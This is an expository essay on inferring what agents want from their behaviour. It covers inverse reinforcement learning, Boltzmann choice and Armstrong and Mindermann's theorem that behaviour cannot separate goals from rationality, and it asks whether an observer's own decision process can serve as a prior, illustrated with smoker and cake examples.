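# Using one's own decision process as a prior for inferring what others want

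## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all study how to infer what a person wants from what that person does. Suppose a man who wishes he could give up smoking buys cigarettes at a shop on his way to work. An observer might conclude that he likes smoking and acts on that preference, or that he would rather not smoke but gives in whenever he passes the shop. Both explanations fit the purchase, and both predict that he will return tomorrow. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a similar smoker to make the point that a model can predict a person well and still fail to identify what the person values.

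One proposed remedy is for the observer, if it also makes decisions, to assume that others decide roughly as it does. Whether this helps depends on exactly what the behaviour leaves undetermined.

### Wants, planning and evidence

A *reward function* describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each state the agent might be in, or to each action it might take. A *planner* turns those wants into actions, and it includes the agent's foresight, habits, errors and biases. Together they produce a *policy*, which maps every situation to the agent's action in it, including situations in which nobody has seen the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. Any pair of planner and reward function that yields the observed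 policy is a *decomposition* of it. The smoker's policy has at least two decompositions, one in which the smoker wants to smoke and plans competently, and another in which the smoker wants to quit but has a planner with a bias toward giving in to temptation.

To choose between hypotheses, the observer needs a *prior*, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the behaviour, and a *likelihood*, which is the probability of that behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the products to add up to one.

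An invented example shows how much the inference depends on the prior. A man with a steady planner does what he values on 95% of mornings, while a man with a tempted planner buys cigarettes on 95% of mornings whatever he values. An observer starts with even odds on whether a particular man wants to smoke or to quit. If the observer is certain that everybody has the steady planner, one purchase cuts the probability that the man wants to quit from 50% to 5%, and ten purchases bring it practically to zero. If the observer instead gives the tempted planner a 50% chance, one purchase cuts that probability to about 34%, and even a thousand purchases only bring it down to about a third.

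Armstrong and Mindermann put the general point in one line:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The likelihood of a policy, given a reward function, is an average over all the planners the agent might have, weighted by their prior probabilities, P(p). Without this prior, the likelihood is undefined. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows, as its main result, that complete knowledge of the policy does not make up for the missing prior, even with a preference for simple explanations.

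### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two usual assumptions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a machine learning method that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Ng and Russell (2000) gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally, meaning that in every situation it takes an action with the highest expected long-run reward. Even under this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because every policy is optimal for it.

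*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) observes that IRL methods assume a person acts effectively to get what they want. This assumption fits the smoker poorly, because he buys cigarettes against his own resolution. If we assume he acts optimally, we must conclude that buying is what he most wants, and we cannot treat the purchase as a lapse.

People plainly do make mistakes, so much later work assumes that choice is only noisily optimal. The usual version is *Boltzmann choice*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

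P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes every action some of the time but takes better actions more often, and the number β sets how consistently it favors them. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always picking the best action.

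Suppose the man buys cigarettes on nine mornings out of ten. With two options, buying and walking past, the formula sets β times the difference in their values equal to the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2. For any positive β, buying must therefore be worth more to him than walking past. The model allows for mistakes, but it wrongly classifies the one morning he kept his resolution as the mistake.

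The 2.2 is also ambiguous. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so a man with a β of 1 and a value difference of 2.2 behaves exactly like a man with a β of 2 and a difference of 1.1. His choices alone do not show whether he has a strong preference that he pursues erratically or a weaker one that he pursues more consistently. The formula also gives misleading results when some options are nearly identical. If a shelf holds ten almost identical brands of cigarettes and one packet of nicotine gum that the man values equally, Boltzmann choice predicts that he will choose cigarettes ten times in eleven. The paper's own example is a set of paraphrases of a single answer, which together take about 91% of the probability and leave 9% for an answer that is really different.

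Boltzmann choice is still in use despite these problems. Developers tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a program infers a reward function from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann choice as the standard human model in RLHF, with β usually a single fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall. Boltzmann choice captures a person's failure to pick the best option, but not the process of finding out what they like, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add a separate assumption that the person's estimate of the rewards improves with time.

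The deeper problem is that human errors are systematic. Evans and his co-authors focus on *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. Somebody who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, he changes his mind and takes the $100. Smokers face roughly the same problem, and the standard models are weakest at handling it. *Misspecification* means using a planner model that differs from the agent's actual planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the optimality assumption tolerates no misspecification and that Boltzmann choice tolerates many kinds, but that neither tolerates a wrong discount rate. According to Skalse and Abate, even a mild error in that rate can produce very large errors in the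 inferred reward function.

Evans and his co-authors wrote hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into a model of how an agent plans, and had a program infer wants, beliefs and biases together. In one test, a simulated walker ate at a donut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on a third, when it took a longer route that avoided passing a donut shop. A model without the bias concluded that the walker preferred donuts. The fuller model put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59%, and that figure rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of very noisy choice.

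They asked 50 people about the same trips, and 54% chose the café, with a margin of seven points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split. Another of their experiments gives better evidence that people reason about temptation. Its 120 participants, who had already seen the walker favour the café, gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or steered around it. People seem to bring a fairly rich model of planning to such judgements without being programmed with one.

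### Why a forecast of behaviour is not enough

Skalse and Abate note that when a system only has to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred rewards need not match the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as they help with the imitation.

A system that acts for someone needs to know what that person wants as well as what they will do. Suppose a shopping assistant could predict a smoker's purchases perfectly. It would still have no basis for deciding whether to add cigarettes to his weekly order. Adding them would save him a trip if he wants to smoke, but would do him a disservice if he is trying to stop.

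In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano considers the extreme case of a system with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he regards finding any reasonable account of what the person wants as a wide-open problem. A perfectly accurate model of behaviour only lets the system mimic the person. To do better than the person, the system also needs a model of the person's mistakes to distinguish the behaviour it should keep from the errors it should discard. Christiano grants that crude error models work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

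Instructions help a system infer what a person wants, but they are behaviour too, and they leave things out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people tend to omit whatever seems obvious to them, so a request may have several reasonable readings even for an assistant able to carry out any of them. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), a study of robots that turn camera images and sentences into movements, gives the example "I need room on this table." The sentence specifies no action, so a robot has to infer the physical result the speaker wants before it can move anything. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests this kind of inference by giving a robot only some of a human's goals and having a language model guess the rest.

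### The observer's own case as a guide

Speakers leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and what seems obvious varies from speaker to speaker. A listener who finds the same things obvious as the speaker can fill in what was left out by asking what it would have meant by the same words.

Stuart Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* extends this idea to goals and rationality in general. Most people would agree that somebody who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans, though behaviour alone establishes neither conclusion. Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection reused what was already there, so people judge others with the mental machinery they use on themselves, and that machinery is much the same in everyone. He offers everyday examples but no experiments, so this is a conjecture. From it he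 infers that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality carries information about what they really are. He calls this a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about goals or rationality that observation cannot establish and that selects among decompositions.

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and want *theory of mind*, and they have rival accounts of it. On one account, people apply general rules or causal reasoning to others. On the other, *simulation theory*, people take up the other person's perspective and rely on their own motivations and reasoning ability, as the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* puts it. The roboticist Alan Winfield told Scientific American that he builds robots containing simulations of themselves and of other robots. He expects this to help robots infer the goals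 of those around them, but this has not yet been shown for people.

An observer could use his own motivations as a prior without using his own reasoning ability, or the reverse. He might assume that others *plan* as he does. Somebody who has broken three diets knows that people act against their own resolutions, so he gives the tempted planner a fair prior probability even if he has never wanted a cigarette. The observer might instead assume that others *value* what he values. A contented smoker then assumes that the man at the till enjoys his cigarettes, and somebody who detests smoke assumes that the man must want to stop, though neither has learned anything from the man. Or the observer might assume that *the same inner states go with the same behaviour* in others as in himself. If he winces when he does something he regrets, he will take the man's wince at the till as a sign of regret.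 Armstrong's example of the angry puncher is an inference of this last kind, whereas his remark about drunkenness concerns planning.

*Projection* is the general term for attributing one's own planner, values or states to another agent. A *self-derived prior* is a prior over the other agent's planner, and sometimes its reward function, drawn from the observer's own case. An observer can project correctly in one respect and wrongly in another. For example, someone who has failed to keep to a diet may understand a smoker's weakness of will but have no idea how much he enjoys the first cigarette of the day.

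Using one's own decision process to infer what others want works well enough among humans to go unnoticed, but it often fails with non-humans. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong observes that people also attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. He expects that humans and an alien race would misjudge each other's motives however much information either had. An artificial observer might be in the alien's position. Behaviour alone does not determine a prior over planners, so we need to ask whether an observer's own decision process can supply one, and whether that prior would be true of humans.

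## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from rationality

Suppose an observer has watched a smoker for so long that it can predict everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann begin with such an observer because if it still cannot tell what the smoker wants, more data will not help.

The observer knows the man's environment: the possible states, the actions open to him, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also knows his whole policy π, which picks a single action in every state. It does not know his planner p or his reward function R, which may give any number from −1 to 1 to each combination of state and action. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and reward function that together produce π a *compatible* pair. All compatible pairs predict the same actions, so watching him for longer would not favour one pair over another.

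### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function, including R, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π. The smoker may want to smoke, to quit or to collect stamps, and we can pair each of these goals with a planner that sends him into the shop regardless.

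The second half of the theorem concerns planners. Any planner that produces π for some reward function forms a compatible pair with that function by definition. Behaviour therefore excludes no reward functions, and the only planners it excludes are those that never produce it, such as one that walks past every shop whatever the man wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proofs trivial and compare the result to Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows only from premises about what is.

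A system that acts on a guess about someone's wants may pay heavily for this. The usual measure of the cost is *regret*, which is the value the best possible policy would earn minus the value the chosen policy earns. If σ is the policy of a system trying to help, its regret under a reward function R is:

Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R)

Here V*(R) is the most that any policy can expect to earn if R is the true reward function, and V(σ, R) is what σ can expect to earn. Without any assumption about the human planner, the following bound holds for every σ:

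max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ · (max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R))

Whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose a shopping assistant decides each week, for ten weeks, whether to add cigarettes to a smoker's order. If he wants to smoke, each week with cigarettes is worth one point and each week without them is worth zero. If he wants to quit, the values are reversed. The assistant can lose at most ten points. If it adds cigarettes in six of the weeks, it loses four points if he wants to smoke and six if he wants to quit. The two losses always add up to ten, so the larger one is never below five. The assistant can get it down to five only by adding cigarettes in exactly half of the weeks, which serves him poorly whether he wants to smoke or quit.

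The general proof also compares a reward function with its reverse. It comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. If that reward is corrupt, the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes, but it cannot tell whether the reward for cakes is the corrupt one instead. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt the bound by treating human behaviour as a corrupted version of optimal behaviour. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published their paper, saw little novelty in this step and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

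Everitt and colleagues' bound is one of the *no free lunch* theorems, which show that no method does well on every possible problem unless it assumes something about the problem. They call their theorem unsurprising because it allows any kind of corruption. The standard solution is to give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability, which is a formal version of Occam's razor.

### Degenerate decompositions

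To show that Occam's razor does not help here, Armstrong and Mindermann construct compatible pairs that are simple but tell us nothing useful about the person. They call these pairs *degenerate*, and they need only a few parts to build them:

- The *indifferent planner*, written p_π, returns the policy π for every reward function. It goes with the reward function 0, which gives zero to everything.
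- The *greedy planner*, p_g, takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It goes with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each state and 0 to anything else.
- The *negative* of a planner, −p, does with a reward function what p would do with the reverse of it, so that −p(R) = p(−R).

Suppose the smoker buys cigarettes every morning and walks past the shop every evening, and that the sensible account is that he wants to quit but is weak in the mornings. The table lists that account as (p, R), along with four others that fit his behaviour equally well.

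| Pair | What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | To quit | He succeeds in the evening and gives in to temptation in the morning |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | He would buy in the morning and walk past in the evening whatever he wanted |
| (p_g, R_π) | To buy in the morning and walk past in the evening | He always takes the action he values most |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing exactly what he does | He always takes the action he values least |
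| (−p, −R) | To smoke | He gets what he wants in the morning and defeats himself in the evening |

The indifferent planner returns π by construction. In each state, R_π gives its highest value to the action in the policy, so the greedy planner picks that action. The two negated pairs are compatible because their minus signs cancel: −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The last pair would be the most harmful in practice, because a system that adopted it would work hard to give the man the opposite of what he wants.

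### Why a preference for simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of an object. We can start with the shortest program for any compatible pair and add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function, so that the program prints the policy. To get the first degenerate pair, we add a short instruction that wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and we add the zero reward function. To get the second, we instead add a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does, and a greedy search as the planner. Adding two minus signs to the second pair gives the third. Since we can start from the simplest compatible pair, no degenerate pair is much more complex than that one.

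A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as the single character "0" and requires a very long program for every other pair. Occam's razor would then favour the sensible pair, but only because of how the language was designed. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the conversions above, including the negation of both halves of a pair, lengthens the shortest program by more than a constant c. A *reasonable* language is one for which c seems intuitively low enough. Ordinary programming languages look like good candidates, since a greedy search needs little more than a loop and a comparison.

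For a c-reasonable language, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three degenerate pairs have complexity within c of the minimum for any compatible pair, and that the complexities of (−p, −R) and (p, R) are within c of each other. The size of c matters a good deal because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit. The NIPS reviewer raised this problem with a similar constant in the submitted version and asked for an upper limit, but the published version still relies on intuition for the size of c.

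Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help either. The indifferent planner runs the policy only once. The greedy planner has to run it once for every available action to find the one that earns the 1, unless it is allowed to read the reward function's program, recognise its form and run the policy inside it directly. In that case, it also runs the policy only once.

### The part that remains a conjecture

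These proofs do not establish how complex the sensible pair is. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits, and converting it into any of the degenerate pairs adds at most 500. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit may heavily favour the sensible pair over the degenerate ones if the sensible pair is the simplest. But if the sensible pair needs 1,200,000 bits, the same prior practically rules it out.

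Armstrong and Mindermann believe the second case is closer to the truth, but they state this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9 in the paper) and call their arguments for it "mostly qualitative". It would be hard to do better, because by a reasonable pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and anyone who could define that precisely would have solved most of the problem.

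Their first argument is that human error is intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to reproduce all of this, but so does the policy, which already includes what each person would pay after seeing each number. The argument therefore shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, as their conclusion requires.

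The second argument addresses this gap. A sensible pair contains information about which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, so we could use it to compute the smoker's regret in every state. For the first two degenerate pairs, regret is zero everywhere. If no short program can work out the sensible table of errors from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer. The evidence that no such program exists is that people disagree about the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. They also cite work on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles where people disagree about the rational choice and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is their best argument, although the disagreement might also mean that the short program exists and people are bad at finding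 it.

Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without success. They grant that this is indicative rather than conclusive, and I would give it even less weight than they do.

Physicists have not found the final laws of nature either, but nobody concludes from this that those laws are more complex than a list of every past event.

The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproven. The argument from the reversed pair, (−p, −R), does not depend on it. However long the sensible pair's description is, the reversed pair's description is within c of that length, and nothing in the construction makes the sensible pair's description shorter.

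### An agent with three buttons

In the smoker example, it is hard to forget what we already know about smoking. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent about which we have no such knowledge. The agent, H, can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider can press a third, X. H's entire program is to start by pressing B(0) every turn, switch between B(0) and B(1) each time the outsider presses X, and shut off after a fixed number of turns.

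Armstrong offers three possible reward functions for H. If H's reward is R(0), which counts presses of B(0), then X works like coercive brain surgery that makes H act against its wishes. If it is R(1), which counts presses of B(1), then X releases H from something like tiresome social obligations. R(2) counts presses of B(0) when X has been pressed an even number of times and presses of B(1) otherwise. If H's reward is R(2), X changes what H enjoys, and H is perfectly rational throughout.

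Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth turn. H then scores four out of ten under R(0), six under R(1) and ten under R(2). A well-meaning outsider should never press X if R(0) is right, should press it before the first turn if R(1) is right, and need not care if R(2) is right. Even an outsider who knew H's complete program could not tell from it which of these to do, though Armstrong and Mindermann use two invented poker algorithms to suggest that an agent's inner workings may sometimes reveal more.

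One reader of the post objected that H has no preferences at all, any more than a retractable pen does. Armstrong answered that many human values we have not examined closely are like H, because they shift under influences that we aren't sure are relevant. He also gave a better example than H, a chess program that tries hard to keep its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and it overestimates what a bishop is worth.

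### How this differs from the older ambiguities

Researchers knew long before this result that IRL cannot recover a unique reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the earlier difficulties into two classes. *Representational* ambiguity arises mostly because rewards have no fixed units. For example, subtracting 1 from state rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then dividing by 3 gives 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which lead to the same choices. This class also includes constant reward functions, such as the one that is zero everywhere. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the agent has not faced enough different situations to separate two reward functions that really differ.

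More experiments can remove the ambiguity that comes from observing an agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely change how actions lead to outcomes needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward function, up to a choice of units. But their proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for an agent that randomises its choices in a known way, much as in Boltzmann choice. With ten states and two actions, there are twenty rewards to find, but the policy provides only ten independent numbers, one probability for each state, leaving ten degrees of freedom. The observer can recover all the rewards up to a constant if it also sees the agent act on the same rewards with a different discount factor or in a sufficiently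 different environment, but here too it must know the planner in advance.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes this condition explicit. It defines ambiguity relative to a *behavioural model*, a fixed function from reward functions to policies, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. Two reward functions are indistinguishable when this function maps both to the same policy. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem the function is unknown, so Skalse and Abate treat that as a separate problem, in which the observer has to learn both the reward function and the behavioural model from the same data.

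Suppose a psychologist is studying a mouse that turns left at every junction. If she knows that the mouse plans optimally, she can move the cheese and rebuild the maze to find out whether it wants the cheese. But if the mouse might be acting from habit, it could turn left in every maze and still want the cheese. More mazes would show her more of the mouse's policy, but they wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because Theorem 1 already assumes that she knows the whole policy.

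### Would a simple goal and an effective planner be enough?

The simplicity prior in these results applies to the planner and the reward function together. It seems natural to also require that the reward function be simple on its own and that the planner be effective, meaning that the agent earns much more reward than it would by acting at random.

This eliminates every degenerate pair in the table. No agent can be effective at earning a reward that is always zero. The greedy planner's reward function, R_π, is not simple because it contains the whole policy. An agent is not effective if it always takes the worst action, or if it pursues −R but is good at obtaining R.

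Armstrong and Mindermann reply only to proposals weaker than the combined demand for a simple goal and an effective planner. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not help, because the zero reward function and the greedy planner are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the reward function and planner to be about equally complex excludes the three standard pairs, but we can still divide the complexity in any proportion by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

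Requiring the inferred goal to be simple and effectively pursued fails for other reasons. Like the assumption of optimal choice, it leads the observer to conclude that a man who buys cigarettes every morning wants to smoke, since buying them is a simple goal that he pursues very effectively. People are also much better than chance at acquiring money, staying alive and turning useful energy into waste heat, so an observer could satisfy both conditions by concluding that humanity wants waste heat. And if people are unwittingly making the future worse than random actions would, the effectiveness condition implies that they want a worse future.

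A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a milder assumption, that agents learn from experience. A small child offered a cricket and a cupcake may eat the cricket and cry, but if by the fiftieth offer the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that the child prefers cupcakes. The assumption works well here, but if we applied it to someone's first year of smoking, we would wrongly conclude that they were learning what they prefer when they were forming a habit.

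We could rule out more absurd reward functions by adding more conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest. But "people are mostly effective" and "people learn what they like" are normative assumptions, so an observer who relies on them has accepted the theorem's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from rationality.

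### What human agreement implies

People often agree in their judgements of one another's goals and lapses, even though the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and were not learnt from observation. If each person chose freely among all the compatible pairs, with every possible reward function available, this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.

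The theorem gives weaker support for conclusions about where the priors come from. It shows that a person's policy cannot supply them, but people might inherit them or learn them from others. For example, a child may learn about drunkenness when his mother says that his drunk uncle does not mean what he is shouting. But the mother's remark is also behaviour, and the child needs a prior assumption to treat it as information about what the uncle wants.

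This inference is also in some tension with the case for Conjecture 9. Greater disagreement about what is rational makes it more likely that the sensible pair contains information missing from the policy, but it also leaves less agreement for shared priors to explain. Both can hold if people agree about clear cases, such as the drunk uncle, and differ over harder ones, such as the Allais gambles. Armstrong's conjecture that people judge others with the mental machinery they use on themselves would explain that pattern, since human minds are similar but not identical.

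## How one's own case enters the inference as a prior

If people judge others with the mental machinery they use on themselves, we can write down what this does to the probabilities. Suppose an observer knows the smoker's whole policy π. For each planner p and reward function R that might lie behind it, Bayes' rule gives:

P(p, R | π) = P(π | p, R) · P(p) · P(R) / P(π)

This version assumes that the planner and the reward function are independent before the observer has seen anything. The first factor, P(π | p, R), is 1 if the pair is compatible with the policy and 0 otherwise. Watching the man therefore rules out the incompatible pairs and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

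Those proportions come from P(p) and P(R). P(R) separates the sensible pair (p, R) from the reversed pair (−p, −R) only if the observer already believes that one desire, to smoke or to quit, is more common than the other. Without such a belief, only P(p) can separate them, and this is the term that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. A self-derived prior supplies P(p) from the observer's own planner.

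### If everybody planned as the observer does

The simplest self-derived prior puts all the probability on the observer's own planner, which we can call p_o. Only the reward function is then unknown:

P(R | π) ∝ P(R) if p_o(R) = π, and 0 otherwise

This is ordinary IRL, except that the observer assumes the man plans as it does instead of assuming that he plans optimally. This assumption rules out the reversed pair by giving its planner, −p_o, zero probability. It also rules out the indifferent planner, unless the observer is itself indifferent.

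The exception is when the observer's own behaviour does not depend on what it wants. If the observer would act the same way under R and −R, both reward functions fit. For example, an observer who walks to the same shop every morning out of habit cannot learn from another man's morning walks whether that man likes what he buys there.

If the observer plans perfectly, the absurd goal R_π, which rewards the man for doing exactly what he does, also still fits his behavior, and the observer needs P(R) to reject it. A preference for simple reward functions helps more here than when the planner was unknown, because a short goal such as avoiding smoke is now compared directly with R_π, whose description has to contain either the whole policy or the goal and planner that generate it.

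The older ambiguities of IRL remain. For a perfect planner, rewards still have no fixed units, and the observer may have seen too few situations. If the only shop in town sells both cigarettes and newspapers, knowing how the man plans does not reveal which he came for. But the observer can now find out by watching him in a town where separate shops sell them. The results of Amin and Singh and of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch depend on a known planner, which the observer now assumes it has. If that assumption is right, more data helps again.

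If the observer wrongly assumes that another person shares their decision process, there may be no reward function that fits that person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees a compatible reward function only for policies that the planner can produce. For example, a hyperbolic discounter may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but wait the extra day for the $110 if both payments are a month away. An observer for whom money loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay would choose the earlier payment both times or the later payment both times. No reward function that depends only on the amount of money will make the observer's planner reproduce the hyperbolic discounter's choices. Every such reward function gives those choices zero probability, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

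This failure is useful because it shows the observer that the man plans differently. But the observer can also explain the failure by supposing that he gets special satisfaction from being paid today. If rewards may attach to any state and action, a perfect planner can produce any deterministic policy, since R_π is always available. A perfectly rational observer can therefore interpret whatever people do as exactly what they wanted, and it cannot tell from their behaviour that it has projected the wrong planner onto them.

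### Cake or fruit

Boltzmann choice lets us put numbers on this. Suppose a guest at a weekly lunch chooses between cake and fruit and takes cake 88% of the time. Write D for the value of cake to the guest minus the value of fruit. The formula makes β times D equal to the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12:

β · D ≈ 2

As with the smoker, the choices determine only this product, so each observer fills in the guest's rationality β with its own. An observer with a β of 1 infers a preference strength of 2. An observer with a β of 4 infers a strength of 0.5, which is a mild preference that the guest pursues reliably. An observer with a β of −1, which tends to take whatever it likes less, infers a strength of −2 and concludes that the guest prefers fruit but keeps failing to take it.

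More lunches would make the estimate of the product more precise, with a standard error of about 0.3 after 100 lunches and about 0.03 after 10,000. But even if all three observers agreed that the product is 2.00, they would still disagree about the guest as much as they did at the start.

A Boltzmann chooser with a known β behaves differently when the rewards double, unlike a perfect planner. With a β of 1, a guest whose preference strength was 4 would take cake 98% of the time. Assuming that the guest shares one's own β therefore fixes the scale of the guest's rewards, whether or not the assumption is correct. The scale matters little for a single guest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call rescaling unproblematic because it leaves the order of preferences unchanged.

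It matters more when a host has one slice left and two guests. The first usually takes cake 88% of the time and the second 73%, so the products of β and preference strength are about 2 and 1. A host who assumes that both guests share his own β of 1 treats consistency as strength of desire, and concludes that the first guest wants the slice twice as much. But if the second guest is erratic, with a β of 0.25, her preference strength is 4 to the first guest's 2, and she should have the slice.

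In the cake example, a guest may also follow a policy that the observer's planner cannot produce for any allowed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible difference between two options in a single choice is 2. An observer with a β of 1 would therefore take cake at most 88% of the time, while a guest might take it 95% of the time.

### The observer as a sample of one

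People plainly differ in how consistently they pursue what they want, so an observer who gives everybody its own β claims too much. It could instead treat itself as one individual drawn from a population. Suppose that values of β in the population follow a bell curve with variance s² around some average. The observer does not know the average. Its uncertainty about it is another bell curve, with variance t² around a starting guess m. The observer then considers its own case and finds that its β is b. Its best estimate for somebody else becomes:

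m + w · (b − m), where w = t² / (t² + s²)

The observer's own value, b, might differ from the starting guess for two reasons. The guess may be wrong about the population, which contributes t² to the variance, or the observer may be unusual, which contributes s². The weight w is the first source's share of the total variance, t²/(t² + s²). If t² is 4 and s² is 1, w is 0.8, and the observer should move its estimate four fifths of the way from the starting guess to b.

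When s² is zero, everybody is identical, so the weight is 1 and the observer again puts all the probability on its own planner. When t² is zero, the observer already knows the population average, and its own case adds nothing. One's own case is most useful when one knows little about a group whose members are very similar.

With these numbers and a starting guess m of zero, the observer has no idea whether others tend to pursue their goals or defeat them. It gives a 50% probability to the guest being a perverse planner, with a negative β. If the observer then finds that its own β is 4, its estimate for the guest's β rises to 3.2. The variance of that estimate is 1.8, of which 0.8 comes from the remaining doubt about the population average and 1 from the differences between individuals. The probability that the guest's β is negative falls to about 0.9%. An observer whose own β is only 1 chooses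 more erratically and learns much less from itself about whether others pursue their goals or defeat them, so its estimate is 0.8 and the probability of a negative β is still about 28%.

All of this assumes that the guest comes from the same population as the observer. Let q be the probability that he does. If he does not, suppose that the observer's own case tells it nothing about him and its estimate stays at m. Averaging over the two possibilities gives:

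m + q · w · (b − m)

With a q of 0.9, the weight on the observer's own case drops only from 0.8 to 0.72, but the probability of a perverse planner rises from 0.9% to about 6%, because the observer still assigns even odds to the sign of β for anyone outside its population. With a q of 0.5, that probability is about 25%. For an observer with a clear view of its own planner, the greatest risk is therefore being wrong about who belongs to its population.

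The observer cannot learn s² or q by examining itself. A single value contains no information about how much values vary, and the observer cannot tell from its own planner who else has a similar one. Philosophers noticed this limit long before anyone described it in these terms.

### The argument from analogy and the single case

The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can know that other people think and feel. The traditional answer is the *argument from analogy*. In an 1865 version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, John Stuart Mill argues that other people have bodies like his, which he knows in his own case to be a precondition for feelings. They also show the outward signs that feelings cause in him, so he can infer that they have feelings too.

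Bertrand Russell made the inference an explicit assumption. The last postulate he lists in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) is one of analogy, and he says its most important function is to justify the belief in other minds. Suppose that, wherever we can observe both A and B, we have reason to believe that A causes B. If we then observe A where we cannot check for B, B is probable, and if we observe B where we cannot check for A, A is probable. Somebody who knows that pain makes him groan may thus infer pain from another person's groan. By calling this principle a postulate, Russell concedes that observation alone does not justify the inference.

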